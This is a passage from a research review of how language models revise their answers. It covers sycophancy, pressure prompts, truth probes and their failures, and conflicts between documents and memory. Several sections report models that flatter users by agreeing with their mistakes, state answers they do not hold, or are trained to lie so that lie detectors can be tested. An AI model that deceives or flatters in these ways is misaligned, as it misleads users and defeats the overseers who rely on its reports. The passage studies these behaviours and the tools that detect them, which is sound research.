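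MASK can't directly test how a model responds to evidence. If the pressure prompt also offered new evidence, a changed answer might be an honest revision, so Ren and colleagues excluded such prompts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that this problem is hard to avoid because a prompt can unintentionally change what a model believes. A test with edited passages could address this by including the same passage in both the pressured and the neutral prompt. One of MASK's six categories, as described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), is similar. The prompt privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. This category needs no neutral questions, but it assumes that the model accepted the facts.

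Another option is to change the audience. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer that the user endorsed. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. In both conditions, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. A model that was changing its words to please the user should have returned to the right answer in private. But the user's mistake shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, although separate checks showed that the models understood who would see their answers.

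This is evidence that the models had revised their answers rather than flattered the user, but a habit of agreeing that no longer depends on an audience would look the same. Shapira and colleagues therefore also looked inside open models, setting to zero a very small group of weights that supported agreement with users' mistakes. This left the models' other abilities largely intact, but it also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Agreeing with the user and ordinary updating seem to share some machinery, which makes a clean division between changes in what a model says and changes in what it believes less likely.

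The remaining outcome, where the inner reading changes but the stated answer doesn't, has a behavioural counterpart in group discussions. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) lets several models discuss a question and asks each one privately for its answer after every round. Some models privately gave a false answer that they had not stated in the discussion. In 88% of the turns followed by a false private answer, the model already held that answer before the round, so a late speaker can't explain most of these cases.

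A private answer might only summarise what the group had said. When the researchers asked specifically for the model's own view, the share of false answers at the end fell from 70% to 55% for Gemma, but only from 74% to 71% for GPT-OSS-120B. Much of Gemma's apparent hidden change of mind therefore depended on the wording of the question.

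## The sceptical view of both answers and probes

A sceptic would say that a model's answer and a probe's score may change together for a trivial reason, in which case they don't confirm each other. Suppose a model is given the altered register entry and answers 1934, and the probe's score for the claim about 1931 falls. The model may have copied the year from the passage, and the probe may respond to whether a statement matches the passage, regardless of what the model treats as true. Something similar may have happened to Gemma in the chakras conversation used by Lampinen and colleagues, where its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero as the probe's readings reversed.

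A sceptic of this kind objects that neither a changed answer nor a probe score shows what caused it. The sceptic can still accept that models contain information about the world.

### Probes that fail on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network that learns from a model's activations on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. They read the activations from late layers of a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They then tested the probe on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which were rare in the original data. The ranges below cover three layers.

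| Test statements | Accuracy, trained on original data | Accuracy, with some negations added to training |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | Not tested |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Facts about companies | 72–77% | Not tested |
| Negated facts about companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The original probe did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts. It may have learned to recognise familiar pairings, such as "the earth" and "orbits the sun", which make an ordinary sentence true and its negation false. Adding negations from the other subject to the training data helped only a little, even though that data now included the affirmative version of every test statement.

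Later work has partly solved this problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Adarsh and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple affirmative statements got negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in the middle layers. They also describe earlier research that handled negation by looking for truth in two dimensions instead of one. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so their result can't be explained by choosing a layer that was too early.

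Levinstein and Herrmann also make a more general argument, which would hold even if the problem with negation were completely solved. To train a probe, a researcher needs statements with labels that nobody disputes, which rules out "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true statements that remain are usually also widely believed, easy to verify online and present in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties would score about as well as one that detected truth. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so learns to recognise the background.

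A probe for common belief can mislead a tester who edits evidence. A new register entry doesn't change what most people believe about a bridge, so the probe would keep giving 1931 a high score even if the model had accepted 1934. The tester would wrongly conclude that the model was only repeating the document.

Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's own view. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast prices correctly by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. A probe can likewise extract correct answers from activations that the model uses differently, or not at all.

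### Why consistency can't identify truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also explain why the consistency that contrast-consistent search looks for isn't special to truth. For any property P of a statement x:

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

If P is "commonly believed", the first term is the probability that x is true and commonly believed, and the second is the probability that x is false or not commonly believed. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be perfectly consistent. Checking more laws of probability would rule out some properties but leave many others.

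When they trained such probes on scientific and company facts and their negations, the loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. The minimum possible accuracy is 50%, because researchers keep the better of the two labellings. In two of the three layers, the probes gave affirmative sentences average scores of 0.97 and 0.99 and negated sentences 0.04 and 0.01. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", even though the method subtracts averages to prevent this.

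Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned this into a proof. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question q, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Define a probe by:

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it is useless for finding truth.

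A second theorem starts from any contrast-consistent probe and any other yes-or-no feature. Wherever the probe's classification disagrees with that feature, subtract both of its probabilities from 1. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The new probe now classifies every question by the arbitrary feature, and its loss is the same as before. (The proof uses a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.)

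The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that they can be linear. A model's activations may contain no usable record of whether the number of letters is even. The feature the method finds therefore depends on what is prominent in the activations, which the team tested by adding distractions.

In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods then classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompts included a random opinion from a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion of the film. The researchers acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether two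 words in the prompt matched.

A third experiment implied Alice's opinion without stating it. In the prompt's examples, she answered correctly except on questions about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new questions about companies, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes did well on other subjects, so a quick check on those subjects wouldn't have revealed the problem. The other two methods were less affected.

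Agreement with a document is the same kind of feature as Alice's opinion. If the tester adds a register entry giving the date as 1934 to the prompt, the claim that the date is 1934 matches the register and its negation does not. A label-free probe trained on prompts with such passages could easily find this feature.

Farquhar and colleagues' results are much less damaging to probes trained with labels, which worked well in all their experiments. Such probes can still fail if the labels match some other feature throughout training. In an example from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe trained only on cases where the model complies with a prescribed answer can't distinguish that answer from the truth. When the training data also included labelled cases from contexts where the two differed, a probe separated true from false perfectly in the main model's final layer.

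### What would count as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. The first three are accuracy, coherence and uniformity. *Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. *Coherence* requires it to roughly follow the laws of logic and probability, give the same reading when a sentence is rephrased, and work for compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading it to work across subjects, so a probe that worked for numbers but not cities would fail.

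The fourth standard, *use*, requires the model to rely on the representation to decide what to write. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella, rather than a newspaper, to someone going out in the rain, and a researcher then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Testing use is harder for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect on what a model does also depends on the model's task. For example, a model trying to deceive someone needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does.

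A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and no standard is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since whoever controls a model's prompts and training can trick it into believing falsehoods. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and does less to explain why models succeed. Their choice is a problem for tests that change evidence, because an altered register is such a trick, and a model that accepts 1934 on good evidence would score lower on accuracy. A tester should therefore measure accuracy on unedited questions. The standards also don't specify how a belief should change over time, and tests with edited evidence measure such changes.

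### Separating what the user says from how they say it

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, applies the sceptical argument to answers and internal signals together, using conversations that begin with a short factual question. Tran splits the user's reply to the model's answer into a stance (asking again, agreeing, or saying that the model is wrong) and an optional answer string (the correct answer or a plausible wrong one).

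The main test gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions. Its first answers were correct on 119 and wrong on 81. Tran then continued the same conversations with different replies:

| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Correct answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Says it is wrong, offers nothing else | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
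| Says it is wrong, gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says it is wrong, gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

At least 80% of the 15 correct answers that the model appeared to lose when the user supplied the correct one were scoring errors.

Stating an answer corrected far more errors than any stance did. In every full-size combination of model and dataset that Tran kept, stating the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. The pattern was the same with everyday rewordings, where "I think it's" followed by the correct answer worked much better than "I think you might be off". Qwen2.5 and Llama usually repeated the stated answer word for word.

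Tran concludes that the string changes the answer and the stance doesn't. This is close to true for correcting errors but too simple for losing correct answers, because Qwen lost 71 of its 119 correct answers after an empty challenge. A wrong answer was also less persuasive inside a challenge than when stated plainly, with 30 correct answers lost instead of 77.

The next test used the 81 errors that remained after the model was first asked to answer again. Asking again had corrected only two of them by the fifth turn and three by the tenth, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Giving the model the option to abstain also corrected none. It abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly. When the user supplied the correct answer in the third turn, the model corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

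Two preregistered replications covered four models. Without an answer string, every observed repair rate was below the chosen threshold of 15%. The prompts may partly explain these low rates. In the standard request, the model was instructed not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, although only four errors were corrected when the prompt was just "Again, briefly". Tran also never asked the models to reason before reconsidering, though doing so improved updating considerably in other studies.

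Real evidence gave a similar result. Tran retrieved single sentences from documents about each question and showed the model either the best one that contained the correct answer or the best one that didn't. Across four models, sentences with the answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while sentences without it corrected 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on questions the models had been answering correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

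This is consistent with models copying strings but doesn't prove that they do. A sentence that lacks the answer often contains no evidence for it, so a careful reader wouldn't recover the answer either. A user's assertion is also a kind of evidence. In one variation, Tran supplied a different name for the correct answer. The model corrected 77% of the errors, but only 49% of the corrected answers repeated the supplied name exactly, so copying can't explain all the corrections. To test for copying, the experiment would need evidence that implies the answer without naming it, and matched controls for the wording.

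### Four measures of confidence that disagree

Tran also measured the model's confidence in four ways on the same transcripts. *Stated confidence* is the number the model gives when asked. *Likelihood* is the average probability it assigns to the pieces of text in its answer. For *P(True)*, the model judges whether its own answer is true, and the researcher reads the probability of "true". The fourth measure is a linear probe that Tran trained to predict whether first answers were correct and then froze. These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B after the user's reply:

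| User's reply | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Says it is wrong, gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Says it is wrong, gives the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user supplied the correct answer, accuracy rose to 84.5%, but stated confidence fell and P(True) hardly changed. Measures that change so differently after the same message can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. The exact pattern is specific to this model, but the measures also diverged in other models.

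The probe result is the most troubling for anyone who uses probes to interpret answers. When the model was asked to answer again and stayed wrong, the probe's score rose by 0.38, with increases on 79 of the 80 distinct questions. A model might hold a false belief more firmly after repeating it, so the rise doesn't prove that the probe measures something other than belief. But a request to answer again provides no evidence, and a tester who treated the probe as a truth detector would have been badly misled. Tran calls the score a readout of persistence because it seems to follow the answer the model keeps. The name fits imperfectly, since the score rose more, by 0.64, when the model switched to the correct answer.

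This result held for one model, with support from a second, but failed for four others when Tran tested the probe on questions it hadn't seen in training. On those questions, the probe's score on persistent errors rose after asking again by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. The rise for Qwen2-7B was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. The score fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and for Qwen2.5-14B it fell after asking again but rose after agreement. On questions used to train the probe, the score had risen in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, which made the effect look universal. Tran also didn't alter any activations, so we can't tell from this result whether the feature influences the answers.

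### Asking a model what it thought earlier

Instead of using probes, a tester might ask the model afterwards what it had believed. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the reply describes the model's state after the question, which may differ from its state before it was asked.

The argument is based on a guessing game in which Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B saw ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript, so each model was in the same internal state each time. When Shkolnikov later asked for the secret choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. The differences between runs arose while the model was writing its last answer, so that answer couldn't have reported a choice made separately in each run.

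In a second version, the prompt named the secret choice, for example option 8. The models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. They answered repeated questions the same way nearly every time, whereas without an established choice their answers drifted from one question to the next. An earlier study had interpreted such drift as a changing belief. The models could also explain a choice they had only just made, as though the reason had existed beforehand.

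The experiment is convincing about secret choices but is weaker evidence about factual beliefs. A model that has learned that a bridge opened in 1931 may favour that year in every run. A later answer can reflect this stable preference, but the tester can't tell from that answer alone whether it does. The same caution applies to MASK, which treats the answer to a neutral question in another prompt as evidence of what a model believed when it answered under pressure.

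A single answer can also mislead because it is sampled at random. Shkolnikov showed the models factual records and measured which answer they gave the highest probability before they wrote one. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, often even though the model had given the true one a higher probability. A tester who sees one changed answer after an edit should therefore check the probabilities, or repeat the question, before looking for a deeper cause.

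### Replies to the sceptics

Probes can work on new material, which is some evidence that they detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that used only the words of each statement. Both were trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish translations. The word classifier was right 50% of the time, while the probes were right 96% and 99% of the time in two Llama 2 models. *Social Priors* (2026) trained one truth direction on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 models that had been trained further. It ranked a random true statement above a random false one between 94% and 100% of the time, so the further training hadn't degraded the probe.

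Neither result rules out that the probes detect common belief rather than truth, since a probe for common belief would transfer just as well between ordinary facts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning and concluded that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to text seen in training. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred well between most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lies. Training probes on all the kinds together largely fixed this, so a tester studying sycophancy shouldn't rely on a probe trained only on encyclopaedia facts.

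Interventions address a different objection, that the model may not use the information a probe reads. Schouten and colleagues changed a model's inferences by shifting the activations of premises, though the effect was small. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. Large models distinguished true from false statements well, and moving activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Their study is the best direct reply to the demand for standards, but it leaves room for doubt because Marks and Tegmark could also change answers with a direction that represented only how likely the text was.

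Experiments that alter a model's internal state offer a reply to scepticism about self-reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) inserts a concept into a model's activations during the first turn and removes it before the second. The transcript is the same whether or not a concept was inserted, yet the model's later responses carry information about whether one was and which one, so a later report can depend on an earlier internal state. However, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), models detect such interventions far more reliably than they identify them, and an intervention can simply make a model more inclined to answer "yes".

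A model's self-report also has to depend on the state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training on self-reports teaches models to use signals that merely accompany the state. Reports became more accurate when the researchers altered the model's internal values and trained it to report the altered ones.

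The broadest reply is that people also have to infer each other's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann note that someone who keeps investing in the S&P presumably expects it to rise, whatever they say about it. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a satirical dialogue, the speaker similarly observes that people's stated probabilities often break the rules of probability too, and that researchers still look for a connection between belief and behaviour. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, adds that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so an observer needs a standard of what a rational agent would believe.

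In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann thought that models offered too little behaviour for this approach because they only produced text. That objection has weakened now that models search, run code and carry out long tasks. They accept that a system trained to predict text could have beliefs. An investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs to make money, and a text predictor may likewise benefit from tracking what is true. They regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

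### What result would move a sceptic

To persuade a sceptic, an experiment would need a case where copying, or relying on the usual substitutes for truth, gives the wrong result. In the bridge example, a researcher could train a probe on other subjects, including cases where the truth differs from common belief and from what the prompt asserts, and then freeze it. The model would read two reliable documents, one saying that the bridge opened three years after the town's railway station and the other saying that the station opened in 1931. Neither document would mention 1934, the year the bridge opened.

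The model should answer 1934, and the probe's score for that year should rise. The answer and the score should stay the same when the user only repeats the question or insists on another date. Shifting the activations for the claim about 1934 toward "false" should change the age the model gives for the bridge in a safety report, but not its answers to unrelated questions. If these results held on unseen questions in several families of models, copied strings and common belief would be poor explanations for them. If the shift didn't change the bridge's stated age, a sceptic could fairly say that the probe had found something the model didn't use.

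*Did you lie?* argues that a detector of hidden disagreement between answer and belief must be tested on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and that most existing models trained for this purpose don't meet that requirement. The paper introduces 13 reasoning models, trained so that their written reasoning gives evidence of the hidden belief. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or answer probabilities did much worse when the models had been trained to lie.

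## Why some studies find models stubborn and others find them compliant

Studies disagree about what models do when a document contradicts something they learned. In some experiments the models keep answering from memory, and in others they give the answer in almost any document they are shown. When Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another of the same type, models often still gave the original answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), however, reported memorization ratios below 9% for a model trained to read many passages at once. Much of the disagreement comes from the passages, questions and prompts the researchers chose.

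### Swapped names and fluent forgeries

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models ignore passages with swapped names because the passages make little sense. One of their examples replaces Washington with London, which makes London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. A reader who knows the subject will guess that the passage contains a mistake.

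The researchers had each of eight models answer a question without evidence and write a paragraph supporting its answer. They then picked a different answer and asked ChatGPT to write a realistic paragraph supporting that one. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cited the French government's website, and mentioned the town's royal palace. A separate classifier checked that every paragraph supported its answer. The researchers also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own paragraph, since the model probably had no firm answer.

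One study used questions from PopQA, which asks about things like the directors of films and the capitals of countries, to test two kinds of false passage: existing passages with the answer swapped for a false one, and forgeries written by ChatGPT. The models, especially the three proprietary ones, often kept their original answers after a swap, but they nearly always changed them when given a forgery. This is good evidence that the quality of the passage matters, because the models and the source of the questions were the same. It is weaker evidence that coherence matters, because the forgeries also tend to repeat the false answer, state it emphatically and cite authorities for it, which a swapped passage does only if the original did.

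The models behaved quite differently when they also saw the paragraph they had written themselves. These are the memorization ratios for four of them on PopQA:

| Model | Two contradicting passages | One contradicting, one supporting |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 58.4% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But a model following Bayes' rule would behave similarly. If its odds on Paris are 50 to 1, and two equally reliable passages multiply those odds by 10 and by 1/10, the odds are still 50 to 1. A good reasoner would then keep its first answer nearly every time, so GPT-4's 65.4% might be too low. But the same model had written the supporting paragraph from memory, so the paragraph added no new evidence. A reasoner who knew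 this would ignore it and answer as if given only the contradicting passage. The prompt didn't identify who had written each passage, so the experiment can't show whether the models should have counted the supporting paragraph or ignored it.

The prompts also differed slightly. When all the evidence was on one side, the prompt asked the model to use its own knowledge as well as the information supplied. The prompt for mixed evidence didn't mention the model's own knowledge. This difference should have made the model rely on memory more in the first column of the table, so it can't explain why the model relied on memory more in the second.

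In another test, the researchers cut the contradicting paragraph down to the bare false answer and left the supporting paragraph whole. ChatGPT then chose the false answer 18.8% of the time instead of 56.7%. Cutting the supporting paragraph down to its bare answer made almost no difference. Reasons therefore mattered more for changing ChatGPT's answer than for keeping it, which is sensible if it already had grounds for the answer.

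### Before and after the model has answered

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, published in May 2026 by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, is the most direct attempt to explain these conflicting findings. It proposes that earlier researchers put models in three different situations without noticing. A model may see a document that nothing contradicts, see a document when its own answer is already under consideration, or be told which source to trust.

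Jeripity Venkata used 450 PopQA questions, in three equal groups according to how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page each month. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the right type and put it in one flat sentence, for example that David Nutter directed a film that Gus Trikonis actually directed. This sentence was the whole document. In one condition the prompt contained only the sentence and the question. In another it also told the model what it had answered earlier. In a third the model's answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation, and the user then replied with the false sentence and asked again. These are the context-following rates, with the rates for Llama and DeepSeek in the first column averaged over the three groups:

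| Model | Document alone | Model told its earlier answer | After answering in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

When models saw only the document, the subject's fame hardly affected whether they followed the false sentence, except for Llama. Fame had a considerable effect when the model had already answered in an earlier turn. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence on 94.6% of the obscure questions and 71.0% of the famous ones, and Claude did so on 95.3% and 71.7%. Across the five models, the odds of following it fell by 31% to 40% each time the number of readers rose by a factor of about 2.7. Gemini nearly always followed it, however famous the subject, and its trend disappeared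 in some alternative analyses.

Most of DeepSeek's fall from the 80.2% in the middle column can't be attributed to stubbornness without examining the replies that gave neither the document's answer nor its original one. These made up about a quarter of its replies after an earlier turn, and it kept its original answer in only about a fifth.

Llama sometimes had good reason not to follow the document. The program that picked wrong answers checked their type but not their dates, so one sentence made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited the television series *Breaking Bad* to the film director John Farrow, who died decades before it began. In a context-following rate, rejecting either claim counts as a failure to follow the document.

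The comparison between conditions is also imperfect, because the user introduced the false sentence with the words "New source disagrees" only in the earlier-turn condition. The lower rates may come partly from this announcement of a conflict and partly from the model having already given an answer. The models also got many questions wrong without a document, with closed-book accuracy ranging from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5. When the prompt stated Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other models showed little or no such difference.

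### Three errors in the comparison

In discussing safety, Jeripity Venkata writes that GPT-5.5 follows the document 94.6% of the time even for well-known facts, but the paper's results table gives 71.0% for those facts and 94.6% for obscure ones. The mistake matters to anyone who uses the paper to reconcile the older studies, because the correct figure makes GPT-5.5 look considerably harder to mislead about well-known facts.

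Jeripity Venkata's paper also says Longpre and colleagues found that models ignored the document about 47% of the time across seven models. Longpre and colleagues report no such overall figure, only maximums of about 20% for one model and 75% for another. The nearest number in their text is 47.5%, the share of 40 sampled "other" answers that the model had made up. Jeripity Venkata then subtracts the 47% from the 96% of cases in which Xie and colleagues' models followed a document, and calls the difference a gap of 49 percentage points. Even if both numbers were right, the difference would have no clear meaning, because it subtracts a rate of ignoring documents from a rate of following them.

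The paper cites "Augenstein et al. (2024)" for the finding that models accept a contradicting document when it appears alone but resist it when it appears with evidence that supports their original answer. The preprint number in the reference list belongs to a paper by Xie and colleagues, which reports this finding. One of the four contradictions in the literature the paper sets out to resolve is therefore between two conditions of a single study.

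None of this affects the new measurements, but it does weaken Jeripity Venkata's explanation that the coherence of the passages caused the original clash. The paper never varied coherence, a limitation it lists, so the best evidence on that point is still Xie and colleagues' comparison of swaps and forgeries.

### What the model has been asked to do

If a prompt contains the statement "The director of this film is David Nutter" followed by the question "Who directed this film?", the user may want to know who directed the film or may be setting a reading exercise. A model that treats the prompt as a reading exercise will answer "David Nutter" without accepting the statement as true.

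Jeripity Venkata tested this on 100 of the questions with two instructions: "answer only from the document" and "the document might contain errors, so use your own knowledge." The published context-following rate was 100% for every model under the first instruction and between 6% and 71% under the second. The document contained the false sentence both times, so the models that followed it under the first instruction could usually still have given their own answer.

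The published rates under the second instruction need some unpacking. They agree with the paper's separate breakdown by fame only if they leave out replies that gave neither answer. Putting those replies back gives these counts:

| Model | Published rate | Document's answer, of 100 | Model's own answer, of 100 | Neither, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
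| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Gemini almost never repeated the false sentence, but it gave its own answer less than half the time. Some replies in the last column may be "I don't know" answers, and some may be correct short surnames that the scoring program missed. The paper calls the instruction the most powerful influence in the study, which was true for four of the models. But DeepSeek followed the document less often after answering in an earlier turn than when told to rely on its own knowledge.

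In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) varied the task more systematically. They used questions with at least two defensible answers, found which answer a model consistently preferred, and gave the model a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible passage might attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one to an alien dance party. Each passage appeared in four kinds of task, in which the model had to copy out a sentence, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, or report both its own view and the passage's.

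Contradiction had little effect on copying but lowered scores on every other task. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Sun and colleagues found that when it had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one, and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. So the same model relied too much on memory in the first task and too much on the passage in the second.

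GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer only 5 times in 100 under a similar instruction, far below that 33.7%. The models differ, but the difference in passages probably matters more. Jeripity Venkata used a single unsupported sentence and warned the model about errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from existing datasets of real disagreements, and these passages argued for answers that informed people accept. A model that changes its answer after reading one of them may have disobeyed the instruction, but it hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. Making the instructions stronger or weaker changed overall accuracy but not which kind of passage did the most harm.

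Sun and colleagues also added an explanation of why the passage was right and the model's preferred answer was wrong. The explanation made models rely more on the passage, but when models had to answer from the passage, repeating it to the same length worked about as well or better. Some of the persuasiveness of Xie and colleagues' forgeries may therefore come from repetition.

Conflict can also distort the scoring, because many studies use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the expected one. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and the model under test repeated the advice as instructed. The judge, GPT-4o, marked the answer wrong because it was dangerous, although the answer matched both the passage and the expected answer, which was that toothache can be treated at home. A judge that rejects answers for following the passage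 will make an obedient model look stubborn. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Correcting wrong answers with real documents

In all the experiments described so far, the document was false or at least disputed. People who connect a model to a collection of documents usually want true documents to correct the model's mistaken or outdated memory. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They collected questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, removed those where the answer didn't really contradict the text, and then supplied the real passage. For instance, when a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, they gave it a biography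 stating that he caught cholera.

Across six datasets, three open models kept the wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Llama 2 7B switched to the correct answer 77% of the time on average. In nearly all the remaining cases it gave a new wrong answer, so misreading was a much more common problem than stubbornness.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models rarely ignore realistic documents. But their study differs from Longpre and colleagues' in more than the realism of the text. Kortukov and colleagues chose questions the models had got wrong, where memory is likely to be weak, and Llama 4's results in the previous experiment suggest that some models give up wrong answers more easily than right ones. They also picked the prompt that gave the best reading accuracy on a separate sample. Any of these choices would make models less likely to keep their remembered answers, and the study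 doesn't separate their effects.

In the few cases where a model keeps its old answer despite a passage that contradicts it, the passage is more likely than usual to mention that answer. For example, a model asked to name the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show answered "Beyoncé" from memory. It gave the same answer when shown a passage saying that Coldplay headlined the show, with Beyoncé as a guest. When Llama 2 7B kept its old answer, that answer appeared in the passage 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% among all questions.

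To test whether models kept an old answer partly because it appeared in the prompt, the researchers added it to prompts after the words "Unrelated text". On one dataset, this raised the share of cases in which Llama 2 7B kept its old answer from 0.4% to 12.0%. The added text wasn't evidence for anything, so a model that weighed evidence would have ignored it. Masking the old answer where it occurred naturally had an effect of less than two percentage points and didn't improve accuracy. Many of the affected models apparently moved from one wrong answer to another because they already had trouble with the passage.

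This may explain part of what Xie and colleagues called confirmation bias. Their supporting paragraph also contained the old answer, and some of the paragraph's influence may have come from naming that answer rather than from arguing for it.

### Whether invented conflicts predict real ones

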